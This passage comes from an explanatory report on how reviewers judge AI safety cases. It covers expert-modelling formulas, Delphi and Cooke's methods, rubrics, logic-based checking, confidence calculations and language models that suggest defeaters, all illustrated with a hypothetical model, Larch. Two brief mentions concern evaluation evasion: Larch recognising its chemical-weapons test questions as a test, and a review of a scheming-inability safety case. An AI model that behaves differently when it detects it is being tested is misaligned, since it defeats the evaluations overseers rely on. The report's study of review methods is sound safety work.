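The last technique needs no explanation from the reviewer. An analyst collects many safety cases that she has already judged and scores each on a fixed list of features. A standard statistical method, linear regression, then finds the weights that best reproduce her verdicts. If she had rated documents from 0 to 10, the result might be:

predicted rating = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × independence of the defences + 0.2 × openness about failures

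With scores of 2, 6 and 7 on the three features, Larch would get 1.0 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 4.2. The analyst can compare the weights with those the reviewer says she uses, or apply the formula to documents she hasn't seen. The formula approximates her verdicts, but she may reach them by a quite different process.

### When a formula beats the expert it copies

Such formulas can be more accurate than the people they imitate. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses.

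In 25 of 29 cases, the formula did better than the psychologist whose ratings it was fitted to. Most formulas also did better on patients who weren't used to build them. When Goldberg built the formulas from one-seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% did better than their psychologists. With one-tenth of the patients, 72% did.

The improvement was small, because neither was very accurate. The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses and the average formula's 0.31. Goldberg explains the gap with an equation that, in simplified terms, says:

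psychologist's accuracy = (formula's accuracy × fit) + extra

"Fit" is how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings. "Extra" is what the psychologist gets right that adding up scores can't capture, such as recognising a telling combination. For the average psychologist, the fit was 0.77 and the extra about 0.05, so the equation gives 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29, which is within rounding of the measured figure. The formula loses the 0.05, but imperfect fit doesn't lower its accuracy as it does the psychologist's. Much of that imperfect fit comes from people being tired, bored or distracted and rating the same profile differently on different days.

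Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed most of that inconsistency too. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. A panel of reviewers may therefore gain little from a formula, but a panel takes far more time.

#### Do the weights matter?

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the formulas worked because they had captured the experts' sense of what was important. He and Bernard Corrigan compared them with formulas whose weights were random in size, with only the direction fixed in advance (a higher test score should count in a student's favour, for example). They also tried giving every feature equal weight. The figures are average correlations with the true outcomes:

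| What people predicted | People | Formulas fitted to people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
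| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights did best every time, and random weights did about as well overall as weights copied from people. The experts were useful for knowing which features to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome, but they were much worse at combining them. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn (1972) in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the individual features they had recorded did.

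If a senior reviewer has only a few hours, they are better spent finding out what she notices than deciding whether coverage should count for 50% or 40%. Similarly, MYCIN's builders found that using coarser certainty factors barely changed the program's decisions.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which people predicted better than formulas fitted to their own predictions. Robert Libby (1976) asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the formulas 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for the very skewed distributions of some financial ratios, and most of the formulas then beat the loan officers.

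#### What safety cases lack

All these studies could check predictions against outcomes that didn't depend on the judges' opinions, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. Goldberg intended his method for situations without such outcomes, but he needed 861 diagnoses to show that it worked. Safety cases have almost no outcomes to check against. A developer could fit a formula to a reviewer's verdicts and measure how well it reproduced them, but couldn't show that its verdicts were better than hers. The formula would also reproduce any mistake she makes consistently, such as never considering languages.

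There are also too few verdicts to fit a formula to. In one of Goldberg's smallest tests, he fitted formulas using 33 patients from a single setting, and 62% of them still beat the psychologists they modelled. Thirty-three reviews as thorough as the one of Google DeepMind's safety case would take one person about 11 years. Every patient in Goldberg's study also came with the same 11 numbers. Somebody would have to read a safety case and score its features before a formula could use it, and that reading is a large part of the expert's job.

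A more basic objection is that weighted sums let strengths make up for weaknesses. Like MYCIN's formula for certainty factors, they can't reject a document for one fatal flaw alone, such as Larch recognising the chemists' questions as a test. Goldberg's psychologists worked in a field that also believed certain combinations of scores were especially revealing, but simple sums still beat them. Reviewers' confidence that their judgement is too subtle for a weighted sum therefore isn't strong evidence that it is. Still, a fatal flaw in an argument seems a much clearer exception to adding up scores than anything on a personality questionnaire.

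### Combining several experts' probabilities

Reviewers are sometimes asked for a probability as well as a verdict, such as the probability that Larch refuses at least 98 in 100 requests in every language its users speak. Five specialists may give very different answers. Averaging them is a reasonable start, given how well the psychologists' averaged judgements did in Goldberg's study, but two established methods are designed to improve on it.

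#### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts without the pressures of a meeting. Each reviewer answers privately and gives reasons. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the reviewers may revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, and the coordinator usually reports the median answer.

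Suppose five reviewers first answer 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. The reviewer who answered 20% explains that a similar model refused far less often in languages that were rare in its training text. In the next round, the answers are 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 60%, so the median has fallen from 50% to 35%. Because the other reviewers don't know who gave the reason, they are less likely to accept it out of respect for a senior colleague or dismiss it because it came from a junior one.

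Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individuals' first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists who disagree about something nobody can look up.

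Agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise can also mislead. Reviewers may move towards the median because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, and the final numbers look the same either way. The written reasons are often more useful than the final probability, since a second panel can examine them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method with language models in place of the experts.

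#### Cooke's classical model

The Delphi method gives all experts equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to those who prove good at judging their own uncertainty. He described this "classical model" in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

Each expert answers test questions whose answers are known to the organiser but not to the experts. For Larch, one question might be "Of 1,000 harmful requests in Swahili, how many did last year's version refuse?" A reviewer might answer with three numbers, such as 700, 900 and 970, meaning that she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 700, a 50% chance that it is below 900 and a 95% chance that it is below 970.

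If her sense of her own uncertainty is right, then over 20 such questions the truth should fall below her lowest number about once, above her highest about once, and nine times in each of the two ranges between. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. Here are two invented reviewers:

| | Below lowest | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest | Calibration score |
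|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Reviewer A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Reviewer B is badly overconfident, because the true answer fell outside her range on half the questions. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well by always answering "between 0 and 1,000". An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and is usually set to zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. Of the two reviewers' answers to the real questions, only Reviewer A's would then count.

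Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from most of the test questions and used them to predict the answers to the rest. The weighted answers beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and precision. They were much more precise but somewhat less well calibrated, so the advantage depends partly on how much one values precision.

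Test questions are useful for safety cases because they partly make up for the missing outcomes. Nobody can check whether a release was "safe enough", but a developer can run a test in Swahili and see who predicted the result. The scores would be weaker evidence of how well a reviewer does other parts of the job. A reviewer who predicts refusal rates well may judge poorly whether 1 in 1,000 is an acceptable limit.

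### Writing the judgement down for a language model

With a language model, the builder can write down the reviewer's judgement in ordinary English, as criteria, examples or whole reviews, instead of writing rules like MYCIN's. This is much quicker, but the builder can easily write an instruction that sounds precise and still leaves the difficult judgements to the model.

#### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria and score levels by which a reader judges a document. One criterion for Larch might be:

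| Score | Do the tests cover the claim? |
|---|---|
| 0 | The writer does not say what conditions the tests covered. |
| 1 | The tests omit a condition that could plausibly change the result, and the writer does not mention it. |
| 2 | The writer mentions the omission but does not estimate its effect. |
| 3 | The tests include every such condition, or the writer narrows the claim to match the tests. |

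This is a clear improvement on "Decide whether the evidence is sufficient". Two readers could agree that Larch gets a 2 if its writer lists the English-only tests as a defeater without resolving it. But applying the words "could plausibly change the result" still requires most of the expert's knowledge, because someone has to know that the language of the tests could change the result and that the chemists' choice of keyboard could not.

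Rubrics can be more formal. Yu and colleagues wrote review criteria for assurance cases as logical rules. For each rule, they described the problem that arises when a document breaks it, and possible fixes. They then turned the rules into instructions for language models. Formal wording makes a criterion less ambiguous, but it can't determine how serious a particular gap is.

A rubric also contains decisions that no safety specialist is entitled to make alone. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted new bullets that they thought would stop an attacker more reliably and opponents thought would cause worse injuries. Both sides were arguing about particular bullets, so two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, separated the question of what mattered from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers chose the criteria (stopping an attacker, avoiding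 serious injury and protecting bystanders), and ballistics experts rated each bullet on them. With the criteria weighted equally, the ratings led to a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. With a rubric for Larch, specialists could similarly judge how often a usable answer gets through, and a regulator could decide what rate is too high.

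Some evidence suggests that detailed criteria help language models judge written answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade answers to medical questions, then trained other models on the grades. Training worked better when the judge marked each answer against a checklist than when it gave a single overall score. Checklists drafted by a model also worked better when the model could see an expert's answer while drafting them. The researchers measured success by the quality of the trained models, so the study is only indirect evidence about reviewing. The answers were also far shorter than a safety case.

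A good rubric can require a lot of expert writing. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, about ten for each. Many criteria applied to only one conversation, because what a good reply should mention depends on what the patient has said. A rubric written specifically for Larch might be just as useful, but a reviewer would have to find Larch's flaws before writing it, which would leave little for the tool to do.

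#### Criteria that change during grading

An expert who writes a rubric carefully is still likely to change it once she starts using it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build software with language models use a tool for checking a model's outputs. The tool suggested criteria, the participants graded a sample of outputs, and the tool then looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

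Participants kept revising the criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't anticipated and reinterpreting old ones when an output didn't fit. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Grading requires criteria, but participants had to grade outputs to find out what theirs were. The study was small, and its participants were software developers judging short outputs. Still, the finding fits what Polanyi would have expected and what MYCIN's builders saw when specialists found it easier to correct the program on a particular patient than to state a rule.

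A reviewer might add a criterion about languages only after reading her twentieth safety case, Larch's. She then has to go back and rescore the first 19. If the builder is also testing a tool on those documents, the reviewer may adjust the criteria to suit the tool's answers without noticing. A sensible precaution is to let the rubric change while she works through one set of documents, then freeze its wording before she or the tool sees another.

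An experiment described by Ericsson and Simon suggests a way to tell whether a written rule is complete. Participants learned to sort items, wrote down the rule they were using and sorted a test set. A week later, they sorted the same set again using only what they had written. Their new choices were closer to those of strangers using the same written rule than to their own earlier choices, so the written rules had evidently left out something the participants knew the week before. A builder could test a rubric the same way by giving it to a second reviewer, or to its author months later, and looking for documents whose scores change.

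#### Worked examples and past reviews

Examples can convey what a reviewer can't state as a criterion. A builder might include three short arguments in the model's instructions, each with the reviewer's comments, before the argument it has to review. This technique, called few-shot prompting, needs no further training of the model. But the model may learn the wrong lesson from the examples. If all three arguments rely on tests that left out some languages, it may look for missing languages everywhere and fail to notice when a company tested only short conversations. It helps to choose examples whose flaws look different but share a cause, and to include some sound arguments so that the model doesn't learn to find fault with every argument.

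Builders could also give a model complete past reviews, or train it on them. A few detailed reviews of AI developers' safety documents are public, including METR's, but they record the reviewers' conclusions and much less of how they reached them. METR also dropped some reasonable objections after Anthropic explained privately why they didn't apply, so a model trained on the final review might learn not to raise such objections. A model would learn more from drafts, rejected doubts and the questions sent to the developer, but reviewers rarely publish those.

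## Which parts of a review can be done by rule or calculation?

Kelly's second step, checking the argument's form, requires only the diagram and the rules for drawing one, so a program can do nearly all of it. Researchers have also tried to automate parts of the harder steps by translating claims into logic and by calculating how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. In both cases, people have to supply most of the software's input.

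### Checking the form

To a program, a safety case in GSN or CAE is a set of labelled boxes joined by arrows. The common faults of form are easy to define in those terms:

- Unsupported claim: no arrow leads from the claim to anything below it. GSN lets writers mark a claim as unfinished with a hollow diamond, and a program can list those separately, since the writer already knows about them.
- Circular argument: the program follows the arrows down from a claim and arrives back at the same claim.
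- Duplicate label: two boxes have the same name, so a reference to "Claim 7" could mean either.
- Unused evidence: no claim has an arrow to it.

If Larch's safety case listed a test in Swahili that no claim relied on, a reviewer would want to know how the test went, although unused evidence may just be left over from an earlier draft. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk on automating this work, Bloomfield (2025) lists, among the uses of his team's tools, checks for unused evidence and for parts of the system that the argument never uses.

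A program that checks an argument's diagram for loops can miss circular reasoning in the content. Suppose Larch's maker claims that the filter is reliable because staff found no harmful answers among those that reached users, but the staff used the same filter to search for them. The evidence depends on the claim it supports, but the diagram has no loop for the program to detect.

Two research tools do more than check arrows. According to Yu and colleagues, AdvoCATE, which Ewen Denney and colleagues presented in 2012, supports review with measurements it calculates from the safety case. One such measurement might be the share of claims with evidence beneath them, which would be 100% for Larch. ATTEST, which Muram and Javed introduced in 2023, uses language-processing software in a four-stage review. A program that looks for loops needs only ordinary software testing, but software that analyses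 wording can misinterpret a sentence, so its builders need to compare its results with those of human readers.

### Checking the content with logic

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe a tool that checks some of what the boxes say. It belongs to CLARISSA, a set of tools for Assurance 2.0 funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The user first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment in which the object has that property. For Larch, the result might be:

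| Statement | Object | Property | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Larch with its filter | Gives usable answers to at most 1 in 1,000 requests | Worldwide release |
| Sub-claim A | Larch | Refuses at least 98 in 100 requests | Worldwide release |
| Sub-claim B | The filter | Blocks at least 95 in 100 harmful answers | Worldwide release |
| Evidence for A | Larch | Refused 990 of 1,000 requests | Tests in English |
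| Evidence for B | The filter | Blocked 392 of 400 answers | The chemists' sample |

The tool converts these entries into a logic program, a list of facts and "if-then" rules. Evidence becomes facts, and each step of the argument becomes a rule. In simplified form, Larch's rules are:

- Rule 1: sub-claim A holds if the refusal test supports it and no unresolved defeater counts against it.
- Rule 2: sub-claim B holds if the filter test supports it and no unresolved defeater counts against it.
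- Rule 3: the top claim holds if A and B both hold.

The user then queries the top claim, and the software works backwards from it, as MYCIN did. Rule 3 requires sub-claim A, and Rule 1 fails because the defeater about English-only tests is unresolved. If the user then queries whether the top claim fails, the tool displays the chain of reasons down to the defeater. Anyone could see that from the diagram of a safety case this small, but when there are several hundred boxes, the tool helps the user find which open doubts affect the conclusion.

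This method lets a single objection defeat the whole safety case, which MYCIN's formula and weighted sums could not do. But even a trivial objection can defeat the case until a person refutes it or accepts it as a residual doubt, one whose risk is small enough to tolerate. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system designed to survive two faults. A third fault is always possible, so somebody has to judge whether its likelihood and consequences are acceptable.

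If nobody had recorded the defeater about languages, the query would have succeeded. The software would have proved only that the top claim follows from what people had entered, not that Larch is safe.

#### Rules that look for problems

The tool can also find some problems that nobody has recorded as defeaters, if a specialist has written a suitable rule. Murugesan and colleagues illustrate several kinds with ArduCopter, open-source software for flying drones.

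A consistency rule lists properties that the same thing can't have at the same time. Such a rule would catch the contradiction if Larch's safety case said on page 12 that the model had no web access and on page 90 that it searched the web. Some conflicts are obvious, such as the one between "safe" and "hazardous", but recognising that "has no vulnerabilities" conflicts with "has residual security risks" requires knowledge of the field.

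Adequacy rules specify what support a claim needs. One of ArduCopter's rules requires the software to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous, and the tool can identify which of the three is missing. A completeness rule applies one requirement to every item of a given type. When the team required all assessments of the drone to be finished, the tool flagged the security assessment because it had no record of completion.

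For Larch, a specialist could write a rule that test evidence must come from the environment covered by the claim it supports. The tool would then flag the mismatch between "Tests in English" and "Worldwide release" even if nobody had recorded a defeater. The specialist would still have to list the differences that don't matter.

Murugesan and colleagues report "positive feedback" from people who write and evaluate assurance cases, after trials on aviation and nuclear examples. They refer readers to a project report by Srivatsan Varadarajan and colleagues (2024) for details. The feedback suggests that people found the tool useful, but it doesn't measure how many real flaws the tool found or missed. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper.

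#### Translating the claims

The rule about environments works for Larch only because somebody typed "English" in the last column. If the user had entered "requests for help with a chemical weapon" as the environment for both the claim and the test, both entries would have been accurate, but the rule would have missed the flaw. Part of the reviewer's judgement therefore goes into translating the case into table entries, before the software runs.

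Bloomfield had a language model, Gemini Pro, translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form with a subject, a verb and an object, then translate the results back into English for comparison with the originals. It reproduced 101 claims directly and kept the meaning of another 148, but changed or lost the meaning of 36, or about 13%. At that rate, the translation of a safety case with 50 claims would contain six or seven errors. Newer models may do better, though some of the losses came from the logical form, which could hold little detail.

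The model often dropped qualifications, for example reducing "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". If it similarly reduced "Larch refuses 98 in 100 requests in the languages tested" to "Larch refuses requests", a reviewer would lose the refusal rate and the fact that it applies only to the languages tested, and they need both.

Translating back into English exposes many such losses, but it can also hide errors. One of the 285 entries, "Threat assessment by system architecture", has no verb. If a model supplied "is adequate" where the writer meant "is performed", the translation back would repeat "is adequate" and the two versions would appear to agree. Bloomfield suggests that failed translations can be useful, because a claim that is hard to put into logic may be vague or complicated and deserve a closer look.

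A person also has to judge whether the rules are sound. The software can apply Rule 1 perfectly, but it can't determine whether 990 refusals are a good reason to believe sub-claim A. Assurance 2.0 is meant to reduce this work with "theories", reusable arguments that specialists check once and writers then apply to many systems. A theory might set out how many test requests a developer needs to support a given refusal rate. The tool can check that a writer has supplied everything the theory requires, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the theory is valid and suits the system. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be impossible to find good reasons to trust a finished machine-learning system, because such a system lacks the kind of design that would provide those reasons.

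### Calculating confidence

A logical check gives a yes or no, but a regulator may also want to know how confident to be in that answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in the top claim, or at least which parts of the safety case it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers should form their own view of the weakest parts before asking.

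Confidence here means how probable someone thinks a claim is after examining the support for it. It is separate from any probability stated in the claim. For example, Larch's top claim concerns a rate of 1 in 1,000, and a reviewer might be 70% confident that the true rate is that low.

#### Two simple methods

Suppose a reviewer is only 60% confident in sub-claim A, because the tests were all in English, and 95% confident in sub-claim B. The argument also assumes that the filter works as well on Larch's own answers as on the chemists' 400 answers. Assurance 2.0 calls such an assumption a side-claim, and the reviewer is 80% confident in this one.

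The product method multiplies the three figures (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.456), which gives about 46% confidence in the top claim. The sum of doubts adds up how far each figure falls short of 100% (40% + 5% + 20% = 65%), which leaves 35% confidence.

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline. It rested on seven parts, and the researchers gave each an illustrative confidence between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these confidences gave about 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the other method gave a confidence of zero.

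They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence overall. If all seven parts are equally certain, each needs a confidence of about 99.3%, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A safety case with 50 parts would need about 99.9% for each. One of the seven parts was whether staff would shut the system down in time, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3% rather than, say, 97% for a judgement like that.

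Both methods treat every part as essential, which tends to make the result too low. If Larch refused only 97 in 100 requests and the filter blocked 98 in 100 harmful answers, sub-claim A would be false but the top claim would still be true (0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006). The methods also penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim lowers the total unless it is certain.

#### What if the claims are related?

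The product method assumes that claims are independent, meaning that learning one is false would not change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is doubtful in their example, where several steps might depend on the same team and budget.

When an argument needs all its claims to be true, assuming that they fail independently often makes little difference. If two claims have probabilities of 90% and 95%, multiplying them gives an 85.5% chance that both are true. If the same problem would make both fail, so that the second is false only when the first is, the chance is 90%. If they never fail together, it is 85%, the same result as adding the doubts of 10% and 5% and subtracting the total from 100%.

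The sum of doubts remains valid when claims are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Barrett and colleagues differ, describing it as assuming independence too. If two doubts overlap, the method counts the overlap twice, so it can understate confidence but not overstate it.

Independence matters much more when either of two claims would be enough on its own. For example, two laboratories might separately conclude that Larch refuses at least 98 in 100 requests, and either result would be enough. If the results are independent, a reviewer who is 90% confident in one and 95% in the other can multiply the doubts to get 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 99.5% confidence. But if both laboratories tested only in English, one result may add almost nothing to the other. Confidence might then be only 95%, which leaves ten times as much doubt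 as calculated.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, although their own earlier work proposed both. They now choose a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. The table applies five of their formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
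| All are needed, and their doubts may be related in any way | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but their doubts overlap completely | Highest figure | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

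The same three judgements can produce anything from 55% to 99.7% depending on the formula, so a reviewer has to understand the argument before choosing one. With Larch, a reviewer could easily choose wrongly. The company's calculation depends on both sub-claims, because it needs both the refusal rate and the blocking rate to be as good as claimed. But the product of doubts can look suitable because the filter is a backup for the model's refusals. For confidences of 60% and 95%, the product of doubts would give 98%, while the product of the confidences is 57%.

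The product method suits Barrett and colleagues' example well. Each stage of the response begins only after the previous one has succeeded, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the estimates already account for this. The low result came from the estimates, not from a poor choice of formula.

#### The case against the numbers

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters had usually offered one example with a plausible answer, without running a controlled experiment or checking the method against past cases.

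Graydon and Holloway then changed some of those examples and got implausible answers. In one, a system's safety depended on having a complete list of hazards. They cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, and the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another example averaged a claim at 95% confidence with one at 50%, which gives 72.5%. If the writer splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

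Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. A hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete would fail that earlier check. They call the splitting example contrived, because a reviewer should have less confidence in each small piece of evidence than in the whole. This answers the extreme examples well but helps less with a claim that reviewers accepted despite real doubts. It also isn't evidence that people who use the method reach better decisions.

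Many practitioners share the scepticism. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the calculations mainly for less critical systems, where a company might reasonably accept less confidence in return for less work. An AI system that needs a safety case about chemical weapons is not one of these less critical systems.

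Words can mislead decision-makers too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. They also mention the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk while engineers worried about how the seals would behave in the cold.

#### Using the exercise without trusting the total

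Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible figures, but argue that trying improves a safety case. For example, someone has to notice that the argument depends on the filter's side-claim before they can give that claim a probability.

The figures can also help a developer decide what to work on next. Suppose that tests in more languages would raise the reviewer's confidence in sub-claim A to 90%, and that trying the filter on Larch's own answers would raise her confidence in the side-claim to 95%:

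| | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case as written | 46% | 35% |
| After tests in more languages | 68% | 65% |
| After trying the filter on Larch's own answers | 54% | 50% |

The two methods give different totals, but both show that the language tests would help more. The ranking still depends on her estimates. If she expected the extra tests to raise her confidence in sub-claim A to only 65%, the filter test would come first.

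More detailed models can reveal weak points in the same way. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of which facts depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each fact. Bloomfield and Rushby built one for software testing, using probabilities they admit were "plucked from the air". In their model, faulty software had a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the method for judging test results was unreliable. Requiring a specification that was easier to test against reduced the figure to 13%. Neither percentage means much, but the model drew attention to a step that the original argument had assumed was reliable. In Larch's safety case, the equivalent step is deciding which answers count as refusals, and a reviewer wouldn't need to calculate anything to ask the chemists how they did that.

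## How well do language models find flaws in safety cases?

Language models can look for flaws in a safety case's prose without anyone translating it into logic first. Researchers have tested how well they do this, mostly on assurance cases for cars, medical devices and a particle accelerator. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and are now generations old, so the results are partly out of date. But the problems with how researchers scored the models would affect a test of any model.

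### Suggesting defeaters

The first experiments asked models to list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of an assurance case, rather than to carry out a full review. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed this in 2023 because engineers can miss important defeaters even when they look for them. The engineers often helped build the system, which makes its flaws harder for them to see.

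#### Comparing a model with a known list

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for defeaters and compared its answers with defeaters people had already found. Two of the researchers judged whether the model had matched each known defeater completely, partly or not at all. The model completely matched more than half and missed fewer than 15%. It also found five defeaters that weren't among the known ones.

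A partial match can leave a reviewer with most of the work of identifying a flaw. "The chemists tested only in English" would completely match Larch's known defeater. "The tests may not be representative" might count as a partial match, but a reviewer would still have to work out what was unrepresentative about them.

A tool's recall is the share of known flaws that it finds. Recall alone can make a tool look better than it is, because a model that listed every conceivable doubt about Larch would find all the known flaws. We also need to know the tool's precision, the share of its objections that are real flaws. If a model raised 100 doubts and eight were real flaws, its precision would be 8%, and a reviewer would have to read 92 false alarms. Gohar and colleagues did not report a rate of false alarms. It would have been hard to calculate from their list, since the five new defeaters show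 that the list can omit reasonable objections.

#### Knowing the notation

Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, tested a newer model on nine fragments of assurance cases from the nuclear and aviation industries. The prompts distinguished three kinds of defeater, which for Larch might be:

- a doubt about a claim: Larch may refuse fewer than 98 in 100 requests
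- a doubt about the evidence: the chemists may have miscounted the refusals
- a doubt about the step between them: 990 refusals in English may say little about other languages.

The researchers ran the model with and without a worked example, and with and without background information about the system. They describe the quality of the results as "relatively moderate". The same team had earlier tested GPT-4 Turbo on the notation used in these assurance cases and judged its answers excellent. A model can evidently describe how people write defeaters without being especially good at finding them.

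### What practitioners kept

The project Viger describes went further by asking people who write assurance cases what they thought of a language model's suggestions. Its method, AI-supported eliminative argumentation, builds confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and addressing them one at a time. The model suggests some of the reasons, and engineers decide what to do about them.

In the first part of the project, GPT-4 wrote 171 defeaters for the cruise-control and CERN assurance cases. The developers of those cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors, according to the published summary. This rough measure of precision may be too low, because developers may not like admitting mistakes. About 5% of the defeaters were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. The remaining 70% or so made some sense, at least after repair, but the developers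 did not confirm them.

Viger mentions three reviewers scoring these defeaters, but Rohlinger and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, describe two. The kappas for these defeaters come from two sets of scores, so they don't depend on whether there was a third reviewer.

In the second part, eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the model's suggestions. They found the model especially useful for checking their own first attempt. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If both figures are shares of the same total, people and the model both found the remaining 47% or so. Together they found more than either did alone, as did Greenwell's two readers.

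These results are encouraging for a tool that assists people. But when practitioners add a defeater, they have judged only that it deserves an answer. They might soon have thought of it themselves, or it might turn out not to matter. Some of the researchers also worked for Critical Systems Labs, which has since built defeater generation into its assurance-case software.

Viger argues that a model's fabrications do less harm when it looks for flaws than when it does other work. Suppose an engineer asks whether a car can brake safely at night, and the model replies that it can, thanks to infrared sensors that the car doesn't have. If the engineer believes it, she becomes too confident in the car's safety. If the model instead writes a defeater about those sensors, she wastes a few minutes discovering that they don't exist.

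The argument is sound for the defeaters a model writes, but not for the ones it leaves out. If a model produced forty sensible defeaters for Larch's safety case and none mentioned languages, a reviewer might reasonably feel that the search had been thorough. She could end up more confident in Larch than if she had not used the tool.

### Sorting the suggestions automatically

If practitioners keep only about a third of the suggestions, software that discards the worst ones first would help. Reviewers had scored each part of GPT-4's defeaters from 0 to 2, with 2 the best. Rohlinger and colleagues built a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict those scores.

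The method has three stages:

1. BERT, a small and much older language model, converts the text of each defeater into 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A first classifier learns which patterns of numbers go with which scores for "What" (the flaw) and "Why" (the reason it matters).
3. A second classifier combines those predictions with information from the diagram. It uses whether the defeater refers to a particular box, and how closely its wording resembles that box, the chain of boxes above it and the assurance case as a whole.

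The program scores "Where" by searching for a label such as "Child Claim 9", so it gives a 0 to any defeater that describes the place in words without a label.

The researchers trained the classifier on 32 cruise-control defeaters and 42 CERN defeaters. The two reviewers had given the same "What" and "Why" scores to all but three of these, and the researchers added some artificial examples of rare scores. They then tested the classifier on 42 cruise-control and 50 CERN defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, and its average F1 was 0.84.

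#### What an F1 of 0.84 means

F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

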